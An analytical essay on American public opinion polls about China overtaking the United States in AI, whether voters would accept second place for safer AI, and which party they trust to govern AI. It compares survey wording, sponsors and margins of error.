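People can dislike a Chinese lead without expecting to suffer from it. *What Americans Think About American Power Today* (Chivvis, Wertheim and Schmitter-Emerson, 2026) reports on a late 2025 YouGov survey of 1,500 adults for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, which asked about China overtaking the United States in power and influence. Forty-seven percent thought China had already done so or would within five years, 27 percent thought it would take longer, and 26 percent thought it would never happen. Respondents were most likely to give China the advantage in technology, where 74 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans did so.

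The paper reports that Americans would view a Chinese lead in AI negatively. Yet 62 percent did not expect it to make their own lives worse, including 54 percent who said it would make no difference and 8 percent who expected their lives to improve. A further 24 percent thought their lives would get somewhat worse, and 14 percent much worse.

A narrow majority of Republicans expected to be worse off, while a large majority of Democrats did not. Republicans were 18 percentage points more likely to say "much worse". If independents fell between the two parties, roughly one Republican in four and one Democrat in twenty gave that answer.

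These answers are compatible with RAND's. If 72 percent of Americans are concerned about a Chinese lead in AI and 62 percent think China's rise wouldn't harm their own lives, at least 34 percent must hold both views. This is a rough minimum because the percentages come from different surveys. Much of the concern RAND measured is probably for the country rather than for oneself.

Chivvis and colleagues conclude that the public would not want to bear major costs to keep China from overtaking the United States. That may be right, but their question didn't mention costs. People often pay for things that make no difference to their own lives, as childless taxpayers do for schools. People can also refuse to pay to prevent something they consider a disaster, as Elena does with a Chinese lead.

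More Democrats than Republicans in the survey expected their lives to stay the same or get better under a Chinese lead, but nearly half of Republicans expected this too. The question was about China's power as a whole. A lead in AI alone is a smaller change, so fewer people should expect it to hurt them, unless they think AI will decide everything else.

### Does age explain the party gap?

Young Americans worry much less about China than older ones do, so Republicans' higher average age could explain part of this party gap too. The first row of the table comes from *Gen Z Isn't Concerned About China* (Jin and Kafura, 2026), which breaks down the Chicago Council's threat question by generation.

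| | Older group | Younger group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's rise is a critical threat (Jin and Kafura) | Boomers: 62% | Gen Z: 34% | 28 points |
| Own life would get worse if China overtook the U.S. (Chivvis and colleagues) | 65 and over: 52% | Under 30: 27% | 25 points |
| Concerned about China developing more advanced AI (Reagan Institute) | 65 and over: 84% | Under 30: 62% | 22 points |

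Measuring how much of the party gap comes from age requires comparing Republicans and Democrats of the same age. *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (Silver and Clancy, 2026) provides figures for this comparison on one question. In January 2026 Pew asked 8,512 adults whether China was an enemy, a competitor or a partner of the United States. The table gives the shares who chose "enemy".

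| | Under 50 | 50 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and leaners | 32% | 55% | 44% |
| Democrats and leaners | 10% | 18% | 14% |
| Party gap | 22 points | 37 points | 30 points |

Age explains almost none of the 30-point gap between Republicans and Democrats in calling China an enemy. Among Republicans, 32 percent of those under 50 and 55 percent of those older called China an enemy, compared with 10 and 18 percent among Democrats. Younger Republicans were therefore more likely to do so than older Democrats. If half of each party were under 50, the overall shares would be 43.5 percent of Republicans and 14 percent of Democrats, a gap of 29.5 points. Even if Republicans had 10 more people over 50 in every hundred than Democrats, that would add only about 2 points to the gap.

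The gap between the parties is much wider among people over 50, mainly because older Republicans are much more hostile to China than younger ones. Trump's most committed supporters also differ by age. In *Results from the Reagan Institute Summer Survey*, Shaw, Anderson and Classen (2026) found that MAGA supporters under 30 were 12 to 28 points less likely than MAGA supporters overall to be "extremely concerned" about the various threats from China.

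The party gap might therefore narrow as older Republicans die and younger ones replace them, but only if the young keep their present views, which recent history gives little reason to expect. According to Jin and Kafura, the share of Gen Z who saw China as a critical threat fell from 50 percent in 2020 to 34 percent in 2025, while among Boomers it rose from 42 to 62 percent. Few members of Gen Z were adults in 2020, so the 50 percent figure is shaky, but if it is roughly right, young adults were then at least as worried about China as Boomers were.

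## Accepting second place in exchange for safer AI

Most Americans in both parties say they want safe AI even if it takes longer. But fewer Republicans choose safety if it means falling behind, and Trump's most committed supporters are evenly split if it means China develops AI faster.

### What a trade-off question asks people to give up

Most trade-off questions state a drawback of one of the two goals, with words such as "even if", and what the answer means depends on that drawback. Marcus, who chose tested AI with China ahead, accepts second place. Suppose his sister believes that American companies are years ahead, so she chooses "safe AI, even if development is slower" and still expects her country to keep the lead. A pollster who mentions only slower development will count them both as choosing safety.

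The question also has to ask people to give up something they value. In AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, Ortutay and Sanders reported, 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow. Most respondents therefore already want slower development. They are asked to make a sacrifice only if the pollster mentions losing the lead, and "might lose" is a smaller sacrifice than "will lose".

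The wording of the two options also affects the results. Pollsters call the safety option "careful" or "reasonable", while the alternative is often to build AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Someone who wants fairly quick development and a few firm rules fits neither option and will probably choose safety.

### The polls in order

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a nonprofit that advocates a more cautious approach to AI, ran one of the earlier polls in June 2024. According to TIME, it asked 1,040 Americans to choose between "taking a careful controlled approach" and "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Seventy-five percent of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach.

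That result is weak evidence that voters would accept second place. AIPI described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so a voter who feared China had a good reason to choose it. In the same poll, half of voters wanted the country to use its advantage in AI to stop anyone, itself included, from building a powerful system. Only 23 percent wanted to outpace China as fast as possible, but both options started from the premise that the United States was ahead.

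In March 2025 the polling company Change Research asked voters to choose between "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation" and fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if that increased the risks. *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reports that 62 percent chose strict rules and 20 percent chose fewer. Democrats were the most likely to want strict rules, but majorities of Republicans and independents did too. In the same survey, 65 percent said preserving the American lead over China was a worthwhile goal, including 80 percent of Republicans, 61 percent of independents and 53 percent of Democrats. At least 30 percent of Republicans must therefore have wanted both the lead and the strict rules.

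Gallup found even more support for safety in 2025, when it asked a milder question. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 percent of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly. Nine percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible, even with reduced rules. Support for maintaining the rules was 88 percent among Democrats and 79 percent among both Republicans and independents.

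In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters what the top priority of American AI policy should be. The options were "rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations" and "careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States" (Fox News, 2025). Eighty percent chose careful development, and 19 percent chose rapid advancement. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that a majority of every group chose careful development, though Democrats did so more often than Republicans. But Fox didn't tell respondents that careful development would mean losing the lead, so many of them may have expected to have both.

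Change Research did mention China when it polled 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter regulation even if it might mean ceding the lead to China. The summary gives no percentages, but it reports that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, a weaker result than the Republican majority of the year before. Either the mention of China made some Republicans less supportive, or Republican opinion changed during the year.

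In spring 2026, the Politico Poll included a question about putting safety first "even if that means China develops faster". Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* reports that MAGA Trump voters split evenly between safety and speed, at 42 percent each. Among his other voters, 54 percent chose safety. The story gives no figure for Harris voters.

People who chose speed probably still accepted some rules. Only 13 percent of Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI. Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters mostly didn't accept the idea that no regulation was best. He also thought Americans wanted a moderate course and didn't want to shut AI down.

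In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels (*AI Crosstabs*, 2026). Before one question, respondents were told that some leaders wanted to help American companies "innovate quickly and stay ahead of foreign competitors", while some officials worried about national security risks. They then chose between a focus on rapid development, without new review requirements, and a focus on reviewing advanced models before release. Sixty-nine percent chose review and 19 percent chose rapid development. Review had the support of 74 percent of Democrats, 70 percent of independents and 62 percent of Republicans. Neither option mentioned competitors or required respondents to accept falling behind them.

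Three more national polls followed in September, around the time that the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown and Trump rejected it. One of them, *Trump and AI* (2026), was an online poll that asked likely voters whether they prioritized safety or innovation more. Safety was chosen by 76 percent and innovation by 12 percent. Among Democrats, 80 percent chose safety, compared with 77 percent of independents and 73 percent of Republicans.

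The other two September polls found different levels of support for slowing AI development. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 percent of adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. In the Politico Poll, 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk, according to Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026). Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

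Goddard's summary doesn't give the size of the split. Politico's respondents most likely hesitated because the poll mentioned falling behind. A lack of concern can't explain it, since the two polls appeared within two weeks of each other and found a great deal of alarm.

In October, the Republican polling firm Inquire surveyed 501 likely voters in Iowa and 504 in Ohio. In both states, 67 percent said the country should pass reasonable AI safety measures even if it was not always first in the global AI race (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*). About a quarter preferred to put innovation first, with fewer rules. Republicans chose safety by 50 percent to 39 in Iowa and 56 to 38 in Ohio. If about 200 Republicans answered in each state, the gap in Ohio is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap in Iowa could be.

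### How the wording moves the answer

The table orders six of these polls by the price that each attached to safety.

| Poll | Price of choosing safety | All: safety | All: speed or innovation | Democrats: safety | Republicans: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | None | 76% | 12% | 80% | 73% |
| Gallup (Vigers and Lall), 2025 | Slower development | 80% | 9% | 88% | 79% |
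| Change Research, March 2025 | Slower innovation | 62% | 20% | majority | majority |
| Inquire (Stanciuc), October 2026, Iowa and Ohio | U.S. not always first | 67% | 24% and 26% | no figure | 50% and 56% |
| Politico, spring 2026 | China develops faster | no figure | no figure | no figure | MAGA 42%, other Trump voters 54% |
| Politico (Goddard), September 2026 | Potentially falling behind | split | split | no figure | no figure |

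Republican support for safety falls from between 73 and 79 percent, when the tradeoff is nothing or a slower pace, to around half when the tradeoff involves the AI race. The polls also differ in whom they surveyed, since Iowa and Ohio aren't the whole country and not every Trump voter is a Republican, but the drop is large.

Democrats seem to mind second place much less than Republicans do. If Republicans made up 40 percent of Inquire's samples, about 78 percent of everyone else in Iowa and 74 percent in Ohio must have chosen safety, close to the shares of Democrats and independents who do so when the question doesn't mention a race. Mentioning second place thus turns a small party difference into a large one.

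How a poll describes the rules also matters. Gallup and Change Research described similar downsides to safety rules, but support for safety was 18 points higher in Gallup's poll. Gallup asked about *maintaining* rules, which sounds like leaving things as they are, while Change Research asked about *strict* rules.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that, in one survey, support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight questions. A ninth question, on shared international safety standards, included a warning that China might continue without restrictions. Support for that proposal was 55 percent overall and 49 percent among Republicans. Some of the Republicans who did not support it may have objected to foreign influence rather than to the risk of falling behind.

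The most direct evidence comes from an undated poll by America's New Majority Project, which asked the same question twice. At first, 66 percent of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development (66 percent of Republicans and 64 percent of Democrats), and 19 percent preferred policies that allow it. After respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, support for limits fell to 50 percent and support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose to 33 percent.

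A 16-point fall within one interview is large. But people who hear a warning and then get the same question again can guess what the pollster is looking for, and no comparison group heard something else. Randomized tests of messages about the AI race are better evidence. Limits still led by 17 points immediately after the warning, when the warning's effect should have been strongest.

Mentioning China may also reverse the difference between young and old. When Fox asked about careful development and a lead over China, voters under 30 favored caution more than those aged 65 and over. Five months later, Fox asked voters whether to prioritize protecting the public or promoting innovation, without mentioning a rival. Eighty percent chose protection, including 88 percent of the older group and 66 percent of the younger (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of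 innovation*). Older Americans appear to want stricter AI rules in general but to give up more of them when they think about China. That fits their greater fear of China, though the two questions differed in more than the mention of a rival.

The AI Policy Institute also asked likely voters whether they would rather keep powerful AI from America's enemies while "maintaining America's strategic advantage" or give developers the freedom to innovate. Seventy-seven percent of Democrats and 74 percent of Republicans chose the first. Democrats who care little about winning an AI race will still choose an American advantage if it comes with restrictions on AI.

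### Which sponsors have a stake

AIPI favors caution, and its polls find support for it. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of actors, musicians, writers and other creative workers who see AI as a threat to their jobs, commissioned another survey. Jones (2026) reports in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* that AI guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than the belief that America should lead China in technology. This compares separate answers, and a person who supports both guardrails and an American lead hasn't chosen between them.

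Other sponsors lean toward competition. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position in technology. America's New Majority Project divides the electorate into a "New Majority" and a "Left Minority", and it presents its before-and-after result as a way to soften support for restrictions. Neither Inquire's memo nor the published results of *Trump and AI* name a sponsor.

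Polls conducted outside advocacy groups also find majorities for safety. Fox, which employs a Democratic and a Republican polling firm together, found that 80 percent favored careful development. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Both figures are higher than the 69 percent in AIPI's question about foreign competitors.

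The AI Policy Institute's slant is clearer in its summary, which understates partisan differences, than in its data. Majorities of both parties wanted restrictions, but the institute calls the differences between them "negligible" and says the widest gap in its survey was 11 points, on export controls. Its own crosstabs show a 12-point gap on whether to focus on safety review or rapid development. The gap was 17 points when respondents had to choose between a temporary ban on more powerful AI and no regulation, with 73 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans choosing the ban.

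### "Voters want to lead, so they oppose regulation"

The case against AI regulation often comes with an assumption about the public, which can be set out as an argument:

1. Voters want the United States to lead in AI.
2. Regulation would cost the United States its lead.
3. Therefore, voters oppose regulation.

Swartz writes that Trump, Ted Cruz and David Sacks have argued that regulation endangers the US lead in AI. After its 2025 survey, RAND described the public and the White House's AI plan as "in sync".

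Most Americans say it is at least somewhat important for the US to lead in AI, though fewer than half say it is very or extremely important. Whether regulation would make the US lose that lead depends on the regulation. Even if it would, voters who want the lead wouldn't necessarily oppose the regulation. They would also have to believe that it would make the US lose the lead, and value the lead more than whatever the regulation would give them.

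In Gallup's survey, 79 percent of respondents said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80 percent wanted to maintain safety rules even if development slowed. At least 59 percent must therefore have held both views. Some of them presumably didn't think the country would lose its lead by slowing down, and others may have been willing to lose it.

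A defender can repair the argument by making it about informed voters. In this version, people support regulation because pollsters describe second place too gently, and would change their minds if they understood what it meant. "Not always first" suggests that the two countries might take turns, but some of Biden's officials feared that second place would be permanent. None of these polls asked people to accept a permanent Chinese lead. If one did, support for safety would probably fall further, especially among Republicans, since much milder wording has already reduced it.

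That is a good reason to distrust claims that Americans would happily let China win, but it doesn't establish that they oppose regulation. After hearing about the Chinese threat, respondents to America's New Majority Project still preferred limits by 50 percent to 33. Politico's MAGA voters, the group most sympathetic to the argument, were evenly split. A fair poll that spelled out the worst consequences of second place would also have to spell out those of unsafe AI, which could also be permanent. Most of Politico's September respondents thought AI might destroy humanity.

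A survey on autonomous weapons suggests that people can support restrictions even after hearing that enemies might benefit. The University of Maryland gave respondents arguments for and against a treaty banning such weapons, including the argument that giving them up could give enemies an advantage. Seventy-four percent then favored working toward the treaty, including 75 percent of Republicans and 77 percent of Democrats. However, a treaty is easier to accept than domestic regulation because it would also bind enemies.

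### Does regulation cost the lead?

People who think safety rules threaten the American lead in AI argue that tests take time and compliance takes engineers, so a Chinese company that faces fewer rules can catch up. Because the lead is measured in months, even a short delay could matter. Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris in 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off".

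How much a safety rule would reduce a country's lead depends on whether it delays releases or training. Suppose American companies are four months ahead, roughly the gap in Mozilla's September estimate, and Chinese companies keep their pace and face no similar delay. If a law makes the American companies wait three months for a safety review before releasing each model, but they train the next model during the review, their lead in released models shrinks to one month and stays there. If the law makes them stop training for three months per model, the delays add up, and they fall behind with the second model. Pollsters who say that rules would "slow AI development" don't distinguish between these two cases.

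In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that giving up regulation to lead in AI is a bad trade-off. Abiri says it makes sense only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows companies down considerably, and racing ahead without safeguards leaves the country safer.

Abiri argues that a lead wouldn't last, pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. American models were still ahead in October 2026, though by how much depends on the test. If the lead is only a few months long, deregulation can't achieve much, but a few months of delay would also be enough to lose the lead, which weakens Abiri's argument.

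Abiri reports that companies find well-designed rules helpful in streamlining development, and that clear rules attract investment. Much of the research he cites is about environmental regulation, including a 2017 review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. He credits environmental standards with creating the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. This evidence refutes the idea that regulation always holds an industry back, but it doesn't show how long a review of an AI model would take or what a competitor would do in the meantime.

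Abiri's case is stronger on safety. He argues that a race without rules would expose the country to cyberattacks and disinformation first, then to bioweapons, and eventually to AI that nobody can control. A lead that brings those dangers might not be worth having. This is a reason to accept the drawbacks of regulation, but it doesn't show how large they are.

Some rules slow companies down but protect the country's lead. The AI Policy Institute asked about requiring developers of powerful AI to adopt strong cybersecurity, so that foreign governments couldn't get hold of their technology. Seventy-one percent of Republicans and 65 percent of Democrats supported the requirement, even though they were told that critics expected costly compliance and slower development. If a developer spends two months securing a model that China would otherwise have stolen, the United States is further ahead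 than if the developer had released it immediately. So the second premise holds for a long halt in training that China doesn't match, but it fails for some security rules. For many of the policies in between, nobody has measured the effect.

### An answer that costs nothing

Survey respondents who choose safety over the lead give up nothing, and their answers don't put China further ahead. People may answer differently when the choice affects their job or their vote, and there is some evidence that AI doesn't matter much to them. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last on a list of 13 issues that people said they cared about. The result is more convincing because the poll's sponsor had good reason to want a higher ranking. It was a new organization launched by Alex Bores, a Democrat whom the AI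 industry had campaigned against.

Other polls suggest that AI safety could influence votes. Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reports that 71 percent preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. In Iowa and Ohio, more than seven in ten voters told Inquire that they would be more likely to back a Senate candidate who supports safety measures. But respondents didn't have to give anything up to say so either. A Republican who likes such candidates may still care more about taxes or abortion and vote for a Republican who opposes the measures.

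If voters' survey answers are a weak sign that they would accept second place for safer AI, because answering commits them to nothing, they are an equally weak sign that voters would sacrifice much to stay first. Americans' use of Chinese technology is also hard to square with their stated fears. RAND notes that DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's stores after its release in January 2025, and that a third of American adults use TikTok, though most of those users probably saw no conflict between a free app and national security.

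A better test would attach a personal cost to each option, such as a higher electricity bill or a tax. Data centers come closest to a real choice, because the country needs them to stay ahead and someone has to live near them. In an October 2026 poll that Stanciuc cites, 71 percent said they would oppose one near their home. AIPI found that some voters in both parties are more willing to accept one if AI is regulated. Given a choice between a local data center with no AI-specific regulation and no data center, 49 percent of Republicans and 63 percent of Democrats chose no data center. When the data center came with AI guardrails and protections for workers, those shares fell to 29 and 44 percent.

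## Accepting the opposing party in charge of AI

Only about half of each party's supporters say their own party would handle AI better, and more than half of all adults choose neither party. But people can think the opposing party would do worse and still accept it being in charge, as voters on the losing side usually do after an election.

### What it means for a party to lead

A party can lead in AI by holding office while the technology advances, by writing the rules for it, or by controlling the most powerful systems. A government would control those systems mainly through its military and intelligence agencies. Voters may accept one kind of leadership and fear another. For example, a Republican might not mind a Democratic Congress requiring safety tests, but be alarmed by a Democratic president with an AI that could search every American's email.

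From January 2027, Democrats will control Congress while Trump's administration decides how the military and federal agencies use AI. Someone asked then how they feel about "the party in charge of AI" could reasonably think of either party.

Pollsters measuring party trust ask who would "handle" AI better, a word that could cover all three roles as well as data centers, fake videos and lost jobs. Pew Research Center and the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, asked more narrowly about regulation. Politico asked about the Trump administration's record. None of them asked about control of the most powerful systems, where fear of the opposing party should be strongest.

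### Which party Americans trust on AI

Polls seem to conflict on which party the public prefers on AI. In YouGov's *Party Handling of Issues* (2025), 20 percent of adult citizens said Republicans did a better job on AI and 18 percent said Democrats did. NBC News found nearly the same split among registered voters at the start of March 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). Balara's *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (2026) reports that Democrats led 51 percent to 46 percent in a Fox News poll six weeks later.

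The table adds four polls from the autumn, including one from Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026). Navigator, a progressive polling project, asked people to choose between Democrats and "Trump and Republicans".

| Poll | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Chose no party | Democrats' share of those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | December 2025 | 18% | 20% | 63% | 47% |
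| NBC News (The Washington Times) | February–March 2026 | 19% | 20% | 61% | 49% |
| Fox News (Balara) | April 2026 | 51% | 46% | 3% | 53% |
| New York Times/Siena (Rothschild) | September 2026 | 40% | 42% | 18% | 49% |
| Quinnipiac University | September 2026 | 42% | 29% | 29% | 59% |
| AP-NORC (Labow) | September 2026 | 23% | 21% | 56% | 52% |
| Navigator Research | October 2026 | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |

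(Rounding makes some rows add up to 99 or 101.)

Most of these leads could be due to chance. When two shares *p* and *q* come from the same *n* people, the margin of error for the gap between them is:

1.96 × √((*p* + *q* − (*p* − *q*)²)/*n*)

The margin of error on the lead in Fox's poll of 1,001 voters is about 6 points, so a 5-point lead doesn't establish that Democrats were ahead. This margin is twice the usual 3 points because a voter who switches parties changes the gap by two votes. The leads in the YouGov, NBC and AP-NORC polls are also well within their margins. Quinnipiac's 13-point lead and Navigator's 9-point lead are too large to be chance in a national poll of normal size.

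Two of the September polls are hard to reconcile on AI. Republicans led by 2 points in the New York Times/Siena poll, released on September 15, and trailed by 13 in Quinnipiac's, released two weeks later. Quinnipiac's voters were no more Democratic on the economy or immigration. They favored Democrats by 6 points on the economy and 3 on immigration, compared with 7 on both in the New York Times/Siena poll. AI was the only issue on which the New York Times and Siena found Republicans ahead.

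News events may explain part of the difference. Trump refused to slow AI down just before the New York Times/Siena results appeared, and Quinnipiac's respondents had more time to hear about it. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* also described a "significant advantage" for Democrats, based on interviews on September 16–20. But AP-NORC found almost no gap in interviews on September 24–28, so the news can't explain the whole difference.

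Party preference on AI also differs widely by age, which the national totals don't show. Rothschild reports that Republicans trailed by 32 points on AI among voters under 30 and led by 15 among those aged 45 to 64. Voters under 30 most prefer Democrats on AI and also care least about an American lead.

### What changes when people can say "neither"

NBC and Fox each interviewed about 1,000 registered voters, six weeks apart. In NBC's poll, 39 percent chose a party on AI policy, compared with 97 percent in Fox's. Opinion can't have changed that much in six weeks. NBC's voters had other answers available, and 33 percent said neither party was doing a good job, while 24 percent saw little difference between them. Fox's poll recorded almost nobody as undecided, and Fox News (2026) lists no more than 1 percent of its voters as "don't know" on any question about Trump's handling of an issue.

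One respectable poll shows half of voters preferring Democrats on AI, and another shows one in five.

Quinnipiac's poll falls in between. Its interviewers recorded "no difference" only if a voter volunteered it, which 13 percent did, and another 16 percent gave no opinion. AP-NORC let respondents choose one party, neither or both equally, and 39 percent chose neither while nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally.

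Adding a "neither" option doesn't consistently help either party. Between the NBC and Fox polls, the Democratic share rose by 32 points and the Republican share by 26. Many people who have to choose probably pick the party they usually support.

AP-NORC's party figures fit that explanation. Ortutay and Sanders reported that about half of Republicans and half of Democrats trusted their own party more on AI, while roughly 3 in 10 of each trusted neither. If everyone who trusted neither had been forced to choose and had picked their own party, about 80 percent of each group would have chosen their own party. In Fox's poll, 84 percent of Republicans chose Republicans and 13 percent chose Democrats. A forced choice therefore makes party loyalty on AI look much stronger than it is.

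In AP-NORC's poll, only about one in five of each party's supporters trusted the other party more or trusted both equally, so at most that share positively trusted the opposing party. The people who trusted neither are harder to interpret, because they may think it makes no difference who governs or may dread both parties equally. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders, was frustrated with Trump for refusing to regulate AI companies but didn't expect Democrats to do any better.

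Offering "not sure" as an answer also reduces support for Trump's handling of AI. AP-NORC found that 31 percent approved and 67 percent disapproved, leaving almost nobody undecided. In *Trump and AI*, 19 percent of likely voters approved, 52 percent disapproved, and 29 percent were unsure. Among Republicans, 77 percent approved of his work as president, but only 40 percent approved of his AI policy and 42 percent weren't sure. Many Republicans evidently accept their party being in charge of AI without having decided whether it is doing well.

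### More people decline on AI than on other issues

General disgust with politics explains some of these "neither" answers. *Voters favor Democrats on key issues but lack faith in either party* (Beaumont and Sanders, 2026) reports that few registered voters think either party can solve important problems. But people decline to choose more often on AI than on immigration, so disgust can't be the only reason.

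| Chose no party | AI | Immigration | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, December 2025 | 63% | 26% | 33% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | 29% | 9% | 10% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | 44% | 20% | 26% |

In all three polls, more than twice as many people declined to choose between the parties on AI as on immigration. Of the 27 issues YouGov asked about, AI had the largest share of respondents who thought the parties were about the same (30 percent). One in three weren't sure about AI, and only Venezuela had a higher share, by one point.

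People may be unsure because they don't know much about AI policy, or because the parties haven't made their positions clear. Both are probably true, given how divided each party is over AI. Even a voter who follows the subject closely could struggle to say what a Democratic government would do about a powerful new model.

This makes current opinion a poor guide to how people would react if the parties took clear opposing positions. Views on AI could become as divided as those on immigration. In YouGov's poll, 74 percent of citizens chose a party on immigration, compared with 38 percent on AI.

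### Judging a government run by the other side

The Annenberg Public Policy Center came closest to asking about the opposing party being in charge of AI. In February and March 2026, it asked 1,330 adults from a probability panel whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump on eight issues if she had been president instead. The table shows five of the results, which come from the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

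| | Democrats: Harris better | Republicans: Harris worse | All: about the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulating AI | 73% | 68% | 24% |
| Lowering prescription drug costs | 75% | 76% | 19% |
| Health care | 88% | 72% | 12% |
| The economy | 84% | 81% | 11% |
| Immigration | 85% | 85% | 7% |

Americans were less divided over how Harris would have handled AI than over the other issues, but the division was still large. Among Republicans, 56 percent thought she would have been "much worse" at regulating AI and 8 percent thought she would have been better. Among Democrats, 4 percent thought she would have been worse.

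These shares are far higher than in AP-NORC's poll, where half of each party's supporters chose their own party. The question here names two politicians whom nearly everyone has an opinion about, and people who think both would do badly have no answer to choose, except perhaps "about the same". Some Republicans who have never thought about AI policy could say "much worse" because they dislike Harris. Replacing her with an unnamed Democratic president would show how much the answers depend on opinions of her.

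Annenberg also found that 53 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Since 68 percent thought Harris would have done worse, at least 21 percent must have held both views. They wanted more regulation than their own party's government had provided, but didn't trust Harris to provide it.

These Republicans aren't necessarily inconsistent. One might want laws to protect children from chatbots but think Harris would have regulated political speech instead. Another might have refused to say anything good about a Democrat. People can agree with the opposing party that AI needs more rules without being comfortable with that party writing them.

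Pew's March 2025 survey was about the actual government, and Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI more than Democrats did. Thirty-eight percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats distrusted it to do so (Anderson and Bishop). The party in power can explain only part of this distrust, since more than a third of Republicans distrusted a government run by their own party. "The U.S." also includes Congress, the courts and the states, so a Democrat in California may have been thinking of the state government.

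Even so, more Democrats distrusted China to regulate AI (73 percent) than distrusted the United States (56 percent). At least 17 percent of Democrats must therefore have distrusted China without distrusting the United States under Trump. This is the closest thing to a comparison between the opposing party and a rival country on AI, but trusting China less to regulate AI is different from preferring that the United States lead in it.

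In a spring 2026 Politico poll, 55 percent of MAGA Trump voters said the Trump administration had done enough to make sure the United States leads the world in AI, compared with 43 percent of other Trump voters and 26 percent of Harris voters.

A "no" from a Harris voter could mean that Trump should stop selling advanced chips to China, or that he does nothing well. A voter who opposes the AI race could say "yes" as a complaint that the administration has done more than enough to win it. That would help explain why a quarter of Harris voters said yes when, a few months later, only 4 percent of Democrats in *Trump and AI* approved of his AI policy. The samples and questions differ, but people can credit an opponent with pursuing a goal and still object to how he pursues it.

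The 12-point gap between Trump voters inside and outside the MAGA movement is more informative about party loyalty, and grouping them all as "Republicans" would hide it. Fewer than half of the Trump voters outside the movement thought he had done enough.

### The opposing party compared with a foreign rival

No survey seems to have asked Americans to weigh the opposing party's control of AI against a Chinese lead. Outside AI, a few pollsters have put American parties and foreign countries on the same list.

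In October 2024, shortly before the presidential election, Rasmussen Reports asked 1,465 likely voters who America's biggest enemy was (*Are We Our Own Worst Enemy?*, 2024). Thirty percent named the Democratic Party, 20 percent China, 16 percent Republicans, 12 percent Russia, 9 percent Iran and 9 percent domestic extremists. Forty-six percent therefore named one of the two parties, and 41 percent named a foreign country.

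An earlier poll of the same kind, from Joe Biden's presidency, grouped people by their opinion of him. Christianity Daily's *Americans See Political Parties as Biggest Threat, Not Foreign Powers* reports that 38 percent of his strong supporters named Republicans as the biggest enemy and 11 percent named China. Among those who strongly disapproved of him, 44 percent named Democrats and 40 percent named China. Both groups named the opposing party most often, but Biden's critics named China almost as often, which fits Republicans' greater hostility to China.

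Polls about specific domestic threats are more mixed. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Greatest Threat* found that Democrats considered violent white nationalist groups the greatest threat to the country, while Republicans named China. A YouGov (2021) survey taken less than two months after the January 2021 attack on the Capitol found that 56 percent of Democrats thought right-wing extremists at home were a greater threat than any foreign country. When YouGov asked the same question about Antifa, a left-wing movement, every group of respondents it reported on thought foreign powers were the greater threat.

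People can fear violent extremists without fearing the opposing party. A Democrat, for example, can fear white nationalists and get on well with Republican neighbors. Concern about American government also isn't necessarily concern about one party. *Americans Sound the Alarm over Corruption and Democratic Erosion* (Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 2025) reports that corruption and weakening democracy topped the list of critical threats in a July 2025 survey, and that at least half of each party's supporters considered both critical. Each party's supporters may have had the other party in mind, or both groups may have been thinking of the federal government in general.

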